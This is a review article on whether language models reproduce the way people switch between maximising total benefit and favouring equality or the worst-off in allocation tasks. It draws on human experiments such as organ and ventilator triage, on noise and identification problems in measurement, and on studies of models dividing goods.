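# Whether language models reproduce human switching between efficiency and equity in allocation tasks

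## What switching means and how a model could match it

In an allocation task, somebody divides a limited amount of something, such as money, medicine or hours of help, among several people who each want more. Economists and psychologists use these tasks to study what people regard as a good division. They have found that people favour the largest total benefit in some settings, and equal shares or the worst-off person in others. Researchers now give the same tasks to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One reason is that these systems already take part in negotiation, lending and advice on household savings, where goals conflict and no choice is correct in the abstract, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Another is that some social scientists use models as a cheaper substitute for human respondents,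 and will be misled if the models don't switch between rules when people do.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to act as an assistant. A researcher gives the model a prompt, such as a description of three patients and one dose of a drug, and the model generates a reply one token at a time. It samples each token from probabilities that it computes from the prompt and the reply so far.

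### The rules

Suppose there are three people and three possible divisions, with payoffs in units of benefit.

| Option | Payoffs | Total | Gap between best-off and worst-off | Worst-off person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 30, 15, 6 | 51 | 24 | 6 |
| C | 14, 12, 11 | 37 | 3 | 11 |

Efficiency means choosing the division with the largest total, here B. Economists also call this the utilitarian or welfare-maximising choice. Equality means choosing the division with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off person, here A. Maximin, a rule economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, means choosing the division that gives the worst-off person the most, here C.

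Equality and maximin are different rules, although both can be called "fairness". Everybody is better off in C than in A, so a maximin chooser would never pick A over C. An equality chooser would, making all three people poorer to close a gap of 3 units. "Equity" can refer to both rules where the difference does not matter. An experiment that offers only A and B cannot separate them, since both rules select A.

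Studies of fair division add a further standard, envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. If the payoffs are plain money, only A is envy-free. When people value things differently, an allocation can satisfy equality or envy-freeness without satisfying both. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third good and the second person gets the first good, each has something worth 35 to them, so the allocation is equal. But the first person envies the second, whose good she values at 45. If instead the first person gets the first good and the second person gets the second good, the values are 45 and 40, and neither envies the other.

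### When a changed choice counts as switching

A context effect is a change in choices caused by the setting or the description while the payoffs stay the same. Switching is a context effect that moves choices between efficiency and equity. The payoffs must stay the same because, if they changed, a chooser following one fixed rule could appear to switch.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) sets out a rule that behaves this way. The inspiration was hospital triage, where crisis standards of care favour the patients most likely to survive and normal standards give more priority to the sickest. In the paper's illustrative version, the value v of an outcome is a weighted average of the mean benefit and the benefit of the worst-off person. The weight on the worst-off person is v itself, so that person counts for more when the outcome is better overall. Solving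 v = (1 − v) × mean + v × worst gives v = mean / (1 + mean − worst).

In an invented example, two patients need the same ventilator, which would multiply either one's chance of survival by 1.5. Without it, the frailer patient has a 30% chance and the stronger patient 60%. Giving it to the frailer patient makes the chances 45% and 60%, and v is 0.488. Giving it to the stronger patient makes them 30% and 90%, and v is 0.462. The frailer patient therefore gets the ventilator. If the starting chances are cut to a third (10% and 20%), the same formula gives 0.171 for treating the frailer patient and 0.182 for treating the stronger, so the stronger patient gets it.

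A researcher who compares an everyday story with a crisis story therefore has to keep the survival chances identical in both. The researcher also can't deduce which way the shift should go, since Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite family of rules, under which the worst-off count for more as conditions deteriorate. Researchers need human data to judge whether a model shifts in the same direction as people.

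### Level, shift and three hypotheses

The level is how often choosers follow a rule in one context, and the shift is how much that share changes between contexts. If 40% of people choose B over C in an everyday setting and 70% do so in a crisis, the human shift is 30 percentage points. A model that chooses B in 40% of its runs in both settings matches the human level in the everyday setting but has no shift. A model that goes from 65% to 95% matches the human shift but has the wrong level in both settings.

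A model can predict people's responses fairly well and still misestimate how those responses change between conditions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate the answers of 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 interventions on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' average error was 1.07 times that of two standard regression methods when predicting individual responses, but 2.10 times when predicting how much the interventions changed those responses. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best fitted individual responses, the error in the estimated effects grew in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. The models were small (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and the task was not allocation, so the size of the discrepancy may not carry over, but a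 good match in one context is still weak evidence that a model reproduces the shift between contexts.

Suppose that a model does shift. There are three hypotheses about what is going on.

*Tracking* is the hypothesis that the model's shift has the same direction as the human shift and about the same size. Support for it would be a match across several contexts, including some in which people do not move. (A model that moved towards efficiency whenever the wording turned dramatic could pass a single test.)

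*Amplification* is the hypothesis that the model shifts in the same direction as people, but by more. Work outside allocation gives some reason to expect this. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication efforts in which GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of published main effects, often with larger effect sizes than the human originals, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a tendency of models to overestimate behavioural effects. In allocation tasks, the hypothesis would be supported if the model's shift were still larger than the human one after adjusting for differences in how much answers vary.

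A shift is an *artefact* if it comes from training, prompt format, memorised text or failed arithmetic rather than from the morally relevant feature of the context. A choice that follows an irrelevant feature suggests an artefact, as does a shift that disappears once the researcher prints the totals next to the options. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investments and found that moving an option to another place in the menu can change the value a model attaches to it. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested four smaller models on choices between hotel rooms and found that they consistently picked whichever room came first.

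Tracking and amplification describe the size of a shift, while artefact describes its cause, so a shift of exactly the human size can still be an artefact. For example, if the crisis prompt lists the efficient option first and the everyday prompt lists it last, a model that tends to pick the first option will appear to switch between efficiency and equity as people do.

### Why a larger shift need not mean greater sensitivity

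Amplification is the hypothesis most easily mistaken for something else. Suppose a chooser takes the efficient option with probability Φ((μ + βc)/σ). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50%. The context c is 0 in the everyday setting and 1 in the crisis. μ is the chooser's initial leaning towards the efficient option, β is what the crisis adds to that leaning, and σ is the spread of responses around it. The numbers that follow are invented.

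With μ = −0.253, β = 0.777 and σ = 1, the efficient share is Φ(−0.253), or 40%, in the everyday setting and Φ(0.524), or 70%, in the crisis. If σ falls to 0.2 while μ and β stay the same, the everyday share becomes Φ(−1.265), about 10%, and the crisis share becomes Φ(2.62), over 99%. The shift grows from 30 points to 89, even though β, the only term in the formula that expresses sensitivity to the crisis, has not changed.

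A small spread can also hide a shift. With μ = 0.3 and the same β, the share rises from 62% to 86% when σ is 1, but from 93% to practically 100% when σ is 0.2. The second chooser looks almost unaffected by the crisis because its share was already close to 100%.

We cannot tell from shares alone which explanation is true, because shares depend only on the ratios μ/σ and β/σ. A strong preference with a lot of scatter can give the same shares as a weak preference with very little. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, describe this as a familiar identification problem in surveys of human preferences. Some reported amplification may arise in a similar way, because researchers often calculate an effect size by dividing a difference by the standard deviation of the responses. A group with less scatter therefore has a larger effect size for the same difference.

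For language models, the researcher partly controls the spread. Buchanan and Foster show that when a model answers with a single token, its choice rule has the same form as a standard economic model of noisy choice. The probability of token i is exp(uᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where uᵢ is the score the model computes for token i and τ is the temperature. Temperature corresponds to σ, although the noise follows a slightly different curve from the normal one. This difference does not affect the argument. A researcher can therefore enlarge the shift by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2, without changing the model's scores. At temperature 0 the model always gives the top-scoring answer, so the shift on any one question is either 0 or 100 points.

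A better comparison uses the indifference point, the amount of total benefit a chooser will give up for more equity before switching to the efficient option. Researchers can find it by varying how much larger the efficient option's total is. In the example, B's total exceeds C's by 14 units. If the earlier numbers describe that choice and each additional unit in B's favour adds 0.1 to the leaning μ + βc, the leaning reaches zero, and the chooser is indifferent, at a difference of 16.5 units in the everyday setting and 8.8 in the crisis. Dividing zero by any σ gives zero, so the steady chooser and the noisy one have the same two indifference points, and both will give up 7.8 fewer units for equity in the crisis.

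Health economists draw the same conclusion about groups of people. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a systematic review, suggests comparing ratios such as willingness to pay when noise may differ between samples. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows algebraically that noisier choices shrink all the estimated weights by the same factor, which cancels out of any ratio between them. Reusens and colleagues applied this approach to language models, using 240 hotel choices to estimate what Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for features such as a harbour view. The amounts were generally higher than those of human guests.

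Indifference points can be unreliable. Buchanan and Foster found that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not, and that this instability is visible only near indifference, which is where this method measures. Researchers should therefore at least present each pair of options in both orders. The method also works only if the model makes a real trade-off. For the four small models that favoured the first hotel room, the estimates implied that they preferred higher prices, and Reusens and colleagues left them out.

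### One model sampled many times is not a population

In a human sample, much of the spread comes from differences between people. If 40 out of 100 people choose B, they presumably see the matter differently from the other 60, and many would choose B again tomorrow. When one model chooses B in 40 out of 100 runs, the same model has made all 100 choices. Reusens and colleagues note that the variation between runs in their own data is sampling noise and does not reflect stable differences between agents. A thousand runs would measure the model's behavior under that prompt more precisely, but the sample would still contain only one chooser.

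Models' answers also usually vary less than people's. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate a person's ability on a five-point scale from sentences containing "even" or "only". The ratings differed between the two words by 2.20 points for people and 3.58 for the model. The larger difference is not clear evidence of amplification, because the model gave the top rating to every "only" sentence on every run, and in a follow-up on some of the sentences its answers hardly varied at temperatures from 0 to 2. Newer models differ considerably from one another. In *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and machine cognition, repeated sampling recovered 72% of the human variability for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*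 (2026) includes a task closer to allocation, about what wages are just, and reports that post-trained models' answers vary less than people's over 200 samples per question. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) recounts an extreme case from earlier work, in which a model answers identically every time and the researcher cannot calculate an effect size.

A common remedy is to give the model a different persona on each run, such as a retired nurse or a young engineer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with GPT-4o on public-opinion questions. They repeated each pairing of persona and question 50 times, and in 57% of pairings the answer never varied. The pooled answers also matched the human survey less closely than the model's own description of how the public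 would answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the pooled answers scored 0.46 and the description scored 0.22. But describing how people divide things is a different task from dividing them, so a model could state the human shift to the percentage point and still choose B every time a user asked it to decide.

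## When people favour the total and when they favour the worst-off

People's shifts between favouring the total and favouring the worst-off range from undetectable to almost 50 percentage points, and a model would have to reproduce these shifts to match human switching. Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical questions about medicine, where a researcher can fix the number of organs or doses and vary the description. Much of it comes from comparing separate groups of respondents, each of whom sees one version. These comparisons show that answers differ between versions, but not whether any one person would answer differently after seeing another version.

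### The good in question

*Efficiency for Lives, Equality for Everything Else* (Li, Colby and Fernbach, 2019) reports that people tend to favour the largest total when they allocate something that saves lives, and equal shares when they allocate other goods. One plausible reason is that money is still worth having when it is split, but a course of treatment split between two people may save neither.

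*Eliciting preferences for redistribution across domains* surveyed a much larger sample, of more than 5,000 nationally representative people in the US, about the distribution of wealth, good educational resources and good health. Respondents accepted more inequality in wealth than in education or health. The two findings seem to point in opposite directions, but they are compatible because somebody can want good health to be widespread and still want the last six kidneys to go to patients in whom they will work. The survey concerned the distribution across a whole society, and no respondent had to let one patient die to narrow a gap. Knowing that a question is about health therefore tells us little about which rule people will apply to it.

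Whether people appear to favour equality also depends on what is being equalised. *Allocating health care resources* describes a questionnaire in which students divided resources between patients in 16 situations. Equal gains in health were the most popular solution in 11 of them, ahead of the largest total. Equal resources became more attractive when the patients started out in more similar health. Equal gains leave a patient who started far behind still far behind, so a respondent who equalises gains can look indifferent to equality if the researcher measures only final health.

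### General principles and particular cases

People favour equality more when asked for a principle than when asked for a decision. Researchers at Rutgers University asked adults of varied ages and backgrounds both kinds of question, using scenarios about vaccines and transplant organs. The direct questions were about principles, such as whether all lives are equal or the young should have priority. The indirect questions were about specific problems, such as who should get 500 vaccines when 1,000 people are at risk. According to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, respondents to the direct questions preferred equal allocation across age groups, or first come, first served. When they had to make an allocation, they favoured younger people and transplant candidates who had joined the waiting list recently, two groups that gain more years from treatment.

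The researchers argue that the direct question activates a moral goal and the allocation problem activates an efficiency goal. Their report gives no effect sizes, though, and the two answers need not conflict. Someone can believe that a 70-year-old's life is worth as much as a 20-year-old's and still give the last dose to the person who will get 50 more years from it. A survey that counts the belief as support for equality and the decision as support for efficiency will record a switch even though the person's view hasn't changed.

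Smaller changes in the description also affect people's judgments. In *How Do People Value Life?*, Li, Vietri and colleagues (2009) had people rate policies for allocating vaccines in a flu epidemic. When the policies were described in terms of lives saved, the ratings followed the number of life years gained. When they were described in terms of lives lost, respondents considered how many years the beneficiaries had already lived.

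Some of the difference between abstract and concrete questions may come from confusion. Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023), in *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, asked 495 people in the US and the UK to choose between two health programmes on a series of screens. Programme A always adds 1.7 years to the life expectancy of the richest fifth of the population and 1.3 years to that of the poorest fifth. The alternative adds 1.3 years for the rich, while its gain for the poor falls from 2.1 years on the first screen to 1.3 on the fourth and lower still on the last. On the fourth screen, the poor gain the same from either programme, so choosing the alternative only gives the rich 0.4 years less. More than a quarter of the sample made this kind of choice, which researchers call levelling down.

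This is one of the few designs that separate equality from maximin. On the fourth screen, the poorest fifth live just as long under either option, so maximin gives no reason to choose the alternative, but equality does because the rich already live longer. In a representative Spanish sample that Comerford and colleagues cite, a majority gave the egalitarian answer, with 558 of 973 people preferring two extra years for the lower socioeconomic group and none for the higher group to two extra years for both.

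Comerford and colleagues told some respondents that the programmes treated COVID-19 and left the condition unnamed for the others. Levelling down was less common in the COVID-19 version. Anger or resentment should have made it more common in an emotive setting, so they conclude that it is at least partly due to confusion about an unfamiliar task. But the COVID-19 scenario is also an emergency, which might push people towards the total for reasons unrelated to clarity. A 2017 survey by Ali and colleagues, which they also discuss, supports their reading. Levelling down was again rarer when the treatment was bowel cancer screening, which is not an emergency, than when it was abstract.

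### Grouped patients and named patients

The best-measured of these effects comes from a very slight change. In *Grouping Promotes Equality*, Colby, DeWitt and Chapman (2015) asked people to allocate six kidneys among 12 patients, six with a high chance of a successful transplant and six with a low chance. The efficient answer is to give all six kidneys to the patients with a high chance.

Colby and colleagues' first study, with 470 participants, varied whether people allocated kidneys to two groups or to individual patients, and whether the chance of success appeared above each group or under each photograph. When both the allocation and the chance of success were at the group level, 40% of participants were fully efficient, compared with 75% when both were at the individual level. In earlier surveys, which asked about groups, many respondents refused to send most of the organs to the group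 with the better prognosis. Colby and colleagues suggest that the group format made people look less efficient than they would be when deciding about individuals.

The later studies kept the details of each patient the same and changed only whether the 12 patients appeared as one group or two. In the second study (246 participants), the two groups were patients of "Mountainview Hospital" and "Sunnyvale Hospital", and the single group was patients of "Mountainview-Sunnyvale Hospital". When patients were shown without names and photographs, 87% of participants were fully efficient with one group and 73% with two. In the third study, which had 1,000 participants and a preregistered analysis, the group labels only repeated the chance of success already printed under each patient. The share of fully efficient allocations still fell when there were two groups, from 85% to 71% with the promising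 patients on the right of the screen and from 76% to 68% with them on the left.

Those figures also show that people's choices were affected by screen layout, which has no moral relevance. Among people who saw a single group, moving the promising patients from the left of the screen to the right raised the efficient share by nine points, about as much as the grouping itself did. Researchers therefore have to randomise positions for people as well as for models.

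Colby and colleagues think grouping matters because people are reluctant to give one group everything. Participants who saw two groups did not mention fairness significantly more often when they explained their choices (8% against 5%), but they did refer more often to individual characteristics such as age, race or appearance (20% against 13%). The researchers regard these explanations as rationalisations, because grouping also reduced efficiency in the second study when participants saw no such characteristics.

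Identifying the patients produced by far the largest shift in these experiments. When participants in the second study saw a photograph, a first name and an age, only 39% were fully efficient with one group and 31% with two, 48 and 42 percentage points lower than without that information. It is hard to attribute this shift to context alone, because age is relevant to efficiency. A participant who wanted to save the most years of life might reasonably prefer a young patient with a low chance of success to an old one with a high chance. But names do seem to have their own influence, since Ritov and Garcia (2022) report that people are more reluctant to reassign a ventilator when they know the name of the patient using it.

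### Scarcity and crisis

In the theory of endogenous inequality aversion, by Echenique and colleagues, priority for the worst-off rises with total welfare, so inequality is tolerable when survival requires it but not in times of abundance. The theory is based on an axiom about scale. If a society prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one, it must still prefer it when everybody's benefit shrinks in the same proportion, but it need not when benefits grow. Triage rules inspired the theory. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for example, give priority in an epidemic to the patients whom a ventilator is most likely to save.

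A simple threshold would not work, because each rule can lead to an outcome in which the hospital should have applied the other. In the earlier example, one ventilator could raise the frailer patient's chance of survival from 30% to 45% or the stronger patient's from 60% to 90%. Suppose the hospital maximises average survival when welfare is below 50% and protects the worst-off patient otherwise. If it maximises the average, it treats the stronger patient and average survival is 60%. By that measure welfare is above the threshold, so the hospital should have protected the worst-off patient. If it does protect the worst-off patient, that patient's chance of survival is 45%, which is below the threshold, so it should have maximised the average.

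Echenique and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the welfare of an outcome, v, satisfy

v = (1 − ρ(v)) × mean + ρ(v) × worst

where the weight ρ(v) on the worst-off rises smoothly from 0, when v is 0, to 1, when v is 1. The earlier formula is the special case in which ρ(v) = v.

The same formula produces a switch when only the supply of ventilators changes. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 are frail and have a 10% chance of survival, while 80 are stronger and have a 50% chance. A ventilator doubles a patient's chance.

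| Ventilators | Who is treated first | Average number of survivors | Frail patients' chance | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Stronger | 82 | 10% | 0.477 |
| 80 | Frail | 74 | 20% | 0.481 |
| 25 | Stronger | 54.5 | 10% | 0.377 |
| 25 | Frail | 46.5 | 20% | 0.368 |

People give ventilators to frail patients first when there are 80 and to stronger patients first when there are 25, with the switch at 60. In both cases, giving frail patients priority means that eight fewer patients survive, but it doubles the frail patients' chances of survival. Someone who gave the worst-off a fixed weight would therefore make the same choice both times, so the switch comes entirely from the fall in overall survival.

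The theory describes what a consistent planner could do, but there is little sign that ordinary people do it. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports an experiment in which participants rated principles for allocating treatment, some after reading that resources were scarce. Scarcity lowered the ratings of every principle, understandably, since any principle then leaves somebody untreated. The fall was largest for allocation by order (0.97 standard deviations) and smallest for priority to patients in the most serious condition (0.62), which was also the highest-rated principle under scarcity. Relative support therefore moved towards the worst-off, whereas under the theory it would move away. But people may assume that the sickest patients also have the most to gain from treatment, in which case their support for treating the sickest first is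 partly support for efficiency. The ventilator example rules out that assumption by giving the stronger patient the larger gain.

In *Are distributional preferences for safety stable?*, Arroyos-Calvera, Covey and McDonald (2023) tested whether people's preferences changed during the pandemic by resurveying participants from 2017 and 2018 in April 2020. The surveys describe a city whose water supply contains dangerous bacteria. One policy saves 20 lives, all in the West zone, and another saves eight lives in each zone, so choosing the even policy saves four fewer lives. Participants also said directly how they would trade off saving the most lives, spreading the benefit, protecting those most at risk and helping themselves. Overall preferences for efficiency, equity and self-interest were very stable.

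That result counts against the idea that a crisis in people's own lives changes which rule they follow. It is weaker evidence about crises described in the question, since the scenario was the same contaminated water both times. This study's equity score measures how equal the gains are. When the West starts with the higher risk (36 deaths per 100,000 against 24 in the East), the policy that saves 20 lives there leaves the West at 16 and the East at 24, while the even policy leaves them at 28 and 16. The policy with the worst equity score then leaves a smaller gap between the zones and protects the worst-off zone better. Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues score benefit to those most at risk separately, but a reader who sees only the word "equity" could easily mistake the even policy for the one that maximin recommends.

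People also consider how someone came to need help. Skitka and Tetlock (1992) found that when resources were scarce, people tended to withhold help from those responsible for their own predicament. When there was enough for everyone, liberals tended to help all claimants, while conservatives still tended to refuse those who were to blame for their need. Efficiency and maximin are defined by payoffs alone, not blame, so an experiment whose stories differ in how patients fell ill does not test the switch between those two rules.

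Scarcity can also make people unwilling to choose between recipients. In *Not taking responsibility* (2017), participants asked to give a reward to one of two equally deserving people tended to discard it instead. This happened in three scenario experiments and one with real incentives. The researchers concluded that participants disliked being responsible for the inequality more than they disliked the inequality itself. Judged by payoffs alone, discarding the reward looks like levelling down, because it reduces the total without making the worst-off person better off.

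### Choices with a real patient

Almost none of these answers had real consequences for anyone. Ethics and law make it practically impossible to let experimental subjects decide which person gets an organ, but cats with kidney failure can also receive transplants, and many go without because their owners can't afford the operation. Sullivan (2020), in *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death*, recruited 311 people online and told them that one participant, drawn at random, would direct $12,000 towards a transplant for one of two real cats.

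Each question fixes three survival times and raises the fourth until the subject switches, which gives the subject's indifference point. In one of Sullivan's examples, patient A lives 24 months with the transplant and 6 without it, and patient B lives x months with it and 9 without it. Treating A gives the two patients 24 and 9 months, and treating B gives them 6 and x. Somebody who maximises total survival switches to B when x passes 27. A maximin chooser never switches, because the shorter survival time is 9 months if A is treated and at most 6 if B is.

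Most subjects (80%) responded to large enough increases in total survival, even when the longer-lived cat got the benefit. Only 4.5% always treated the cat that would die first. A large share looked only at how long the recipient would live after the operation, apparently because they wanted to make good use of the organ. In the example, these subjects would switch at 24 months, three months earlier than somebody who maximises total survival. An observer who assumed that everybody was trading the total against the worst-off would wrongly conclude that these subjects cared even more about the total than somebody who maximises it.

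The subjects had first answered the same questions about imaginary cats. Between the imaginary and the real decision, 46% allocated a transplant differently, and Sullivan classified 25.7% of subjects as a different type of chooser. The group's estimated preferences were the same. Hypothetical surveys may therefore reflect average preferences reasonably well but those of individuals poorly. But some of those changes would probably have occurred without any incentive, because the real decisions always came second and no subject faced the same real decision twice.

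### Who is asked

In experiments with money, results can depend on who takes part. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) found that efficiency and maximin explained students' divisions of money better than a dislike of inequality did, much as Charness and Rabin had shortly before. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) replied that these were students of economics and business, who choose a subject where efficiency is valued and learn early on that it is desirable. In their own experiments, the preference for efficiency was much weaker among people from other fields. They also found that women were more egalitarian than men, but Capraro (2020), in *Gender differences in the trade-off between objective equality and efficiency*, described the evidence for such a difference as relatively weak.

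Training in economics may matter less when the good is health. In *Allocating health care resources*, about 56% of participants studied law and the rest studied economics or business, and there was no comprehensive difference by field, sex, age or income. But in six of the 16 situations, left-wing respondents more often chose equal gains and right-wing respondents more often chose equal resources.

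These differences in level can be large enough to reverse a conclusion about a model. The same answers may look too egalitarian compared with those of economics students and too focused on efficiency compared with those of law students. If the human figures for two contexts come from studies with different participants, a difference between the samples can also be mistaken for a shift between contexts.

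### Several principles or noise

If a line down the middle of the screen changes some people's answers, they may hold more than one principle, and the line reminds them of a different one. Or they may have no settled view and respond, often carelessly, to whatever is in front of them. Which explanation is right matters for models, because if it is the second, a model whose answers didn't shift would not be missing anything of moral interest.

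In most of these designs, careless answers resemble egalitarian ones. A participant who hands out six kidneys at random among the 12 patients gives an average of three to those with a high chance of success, the same number as a participant who deliberately splits them evenly. If half of a sample answered a two-way question about levelling down at random, and nobody else chose to level down, a quarter of the sample would still appear to favour it. Participants can therefore seem to favour equality more when a question is harder to follow.

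People are inconsistent. Sullivan's 46% is the most striking figure because real lives were at stake in half of the comparison. People who see the same kidney-allocation question on different days also sometimes reverse their answers. Inconsistency can also be systematic. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, which had 500 participants across three studies, people gave a treatment's effectiveness more priority over quality of life when they had to supply a matching value than when they chose or rated. This happened both within the same people and between groups. The trade-off did not involve equity, but the method of asking could plausibly affect trade-offs between efficiency and equity in the same way.

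The best evidence that people switch on principle comes from those who plan to switch. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, subjects divided lottery tickets among recipients. If one recipient already holds more tickets than another, giving extra tickets to the one with fewer makes their chances equal before the draw. But if the subject learns that the winning ticket is among those she is handing out, the earlier tickets are worthless, and only an even split gives both recipients the same chance. Many subjects chose the division that was fair before the draw and also left instructions to split their tickets evenly if one of them won. Those most prone to switch were also especially likely to want to keep the freedom to do so. People who were mistaken or answering at random would have no reason to plan the reversal. However, these subjects were switching between two views of fairness, and neither required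 giving up any of the total.

Sullivan's data also contain a pattern that noise would not produce. Of the subjects who favoured equal survival times for the cats, 84% also favoured equality when they divided money among other participants. How strongly a person favours equality compared with other people thus seems to be fairly stable, even if the level of equality people want differs between money and medicine.

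Noise explains why individuals are inconsistent, but it explains planned reversals poorly, so people probably hold several principles and apply them unreliably. There is still little evidence on whether the same person switches between efficiency and equity. The grouping effect, the difference between abstract and concrete scenarios in Comerford and colleagues' survey, and the effect of scarcity on ratings were all found by comparing separate samples. A shift of 11 percentage points towards equality could mean that 11% of people moved that way, or that 30% did while 19% moved the other way. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people both versions, and give some of them the same version twice to see how often answers change when the context does not.

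The table lists the effects with the direction in which each moves human choices.

| Change in context | Direction | Size | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving resource instead of another good | Towards efficiency | No common measure | Li, Colby and Fernbach; a large survey on the distribution of health and wealth asked a different question and found more equality for health |
| Concrete allocation problem instead of general principle | Towards efficiency | Not stated in the project report | Several vaccine and organ scenarios from one project |
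| COVID-19 scenario instead of abstract programme | Less levelling down | More than a quarter of the whole sample levelled down | Comerford and colleagues; same direction in an earlier survey on cancer screening |
| Two groups of patients instead of one | Towards equality | 8 to 14 points fewer fully efficient allocations | Strongest: two main studies and two supplementary ones, all by Colby and colleagues |
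| Photographs, names and ages shown | Away from efficiency | 42 to 48 points | One study, in which age is a confound; Ritov and Garcia find a related effect of names |
| Resources described as scarce | Relative support towards the sickest | Ratings fall by 0.62 to 0.97 standard deviations, least for the sickest | One experiment |
| Respondents living through a pandemic | None overall | Stable preferences | Same people before and during the pandemic |
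| Real patient instead of imaginary one | None on average | 46% allocate a transplant differently | One experiment, with cats |
| Participants from outside economics | Towards equality | Much weaker preference for efficiency | Disputed: found with money, no comprehensive difference between fields with health |

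## Dividing goods and money among several people

When six kidneys are available for 12 patients, it is easy to see which allocation gives the largest total. Dividing several different goods among people who value them differently is harder, because the chooser has to find a good division before choosing it. In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) gave a questionnaire with ten such problems to three groups of students in class at the University of Bonn: first- and second-year economics students, law students, and advanced economics students who knew something about theories of fairness.

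Hosseini and Khanna gave the same ten problems to four models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered each problem 100 times at temperature 1. The prompt stated what each good was worth to each person, allowed the model to throw goods away, and asked for the division it considered fairest. A second prompt asked the model to restate its answer in a fixed format, so the format could not influence the choice. The models received one problem per prompt, whereas the students received all ten in one questionnaire.

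Because the payoffs differ from problem to problem, comparing people's answers with the models' mostly shows how often each favors equity or efficiency. The evidence about switching between the two comes from further tests in which Hosseini and Khanna kept the payoffs the same and changed something else.

### An equal division that leaves everybody worse off

In the sixth problem, three people share four goods, which they value as follows.

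| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

Each good can go to any of the three people or to nobody, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible divisions. These are the five that students gave most often.

| Person 1 / Person 2 / Person 3 | Payoffs | Total | Rules satisfied | Students |
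|---|---|---|---|---|
| D / A and B / C | 45, 45, 45 | 135 | Equality | 32.6% |
| A / B and C / D | 48, 60, 52 | 160 | Maximin, envy-freeness | 28.1% |
| A / C / D (B thrown away) | 48, 40, 52 | 140 | Envy-freeness | 18.4% |
| A / B / C and D | 48, 20, 97 | 165 | Efficiency | 7.9% |
| A and B / C / D | 52, 40, 52 | 144 | None of the four | 2.6% |

The most popular answer among students gives everybody less than the second most popular. Person 1 gets 3 fewer units, Person 2 gets 15 fewer and Person 3 gets 7 fewer, and the only gain is equality. Comerford and colleagues found the same levelling down in their survey about life expectancy, although here nobody starts out richer than anybody else.

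GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. In this problem, only Llama 3 clearly fits Hosseini and Khanna's conclusion that models put efficiency ahead of fairness. It chose the largest total in 69% of its answers. GPT-4o and Claude most often gave the second division in the table (43% and 57%), which lowers the total by only 5 units and raises the worst-off person from 20 to 48. Gemini's most common answer, at 29%, was the division that throws Good B away.

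The totals for all ten problems show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of answers that satisfy each rule. One division can satisfy several rules.

| | Efficiency | Maximin | Equality | Envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12.4 | 34.4 | 30.7 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 33.3 | 8.5 | 40.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 24.1 | 7.7 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 14.4 | 7.9 | 38.6 |
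| Llama 3 70B | 36.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 25.8 |

GPT-4o is close to the students on maximin and envy-freeness. It chooses the largest total twice as often as they do and the smallest gap (equality) about a quarter as often. If we counted equality and maximin together as "fairness", we would miss that, of the two, GPT-4o differs from the students only on equality.

Hosseini and Khanna also count a division as efficient if it is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could get more without somebody else getting less. By this standard, 68.7% of GPT-4o's answers are efficient, compared with 45.8% of the students'. But this is a much weaker standard than requiring the largest total. The maximin division in the table above is also Pareto optimal, so a high score doesn't show that a model prioritizes the total over the worst-off person's share.

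The models sometimes sacrificed part of the total. In the first problem, two people share three goods, the third of which is worth only 5 to either of them. If each person gets their favourite and the third good is thrown away, they end up with 49 and 48, and neither envies the other. Most students (70.4%) and all four models chose this allocation, although keeping the third good would have made the total larger.

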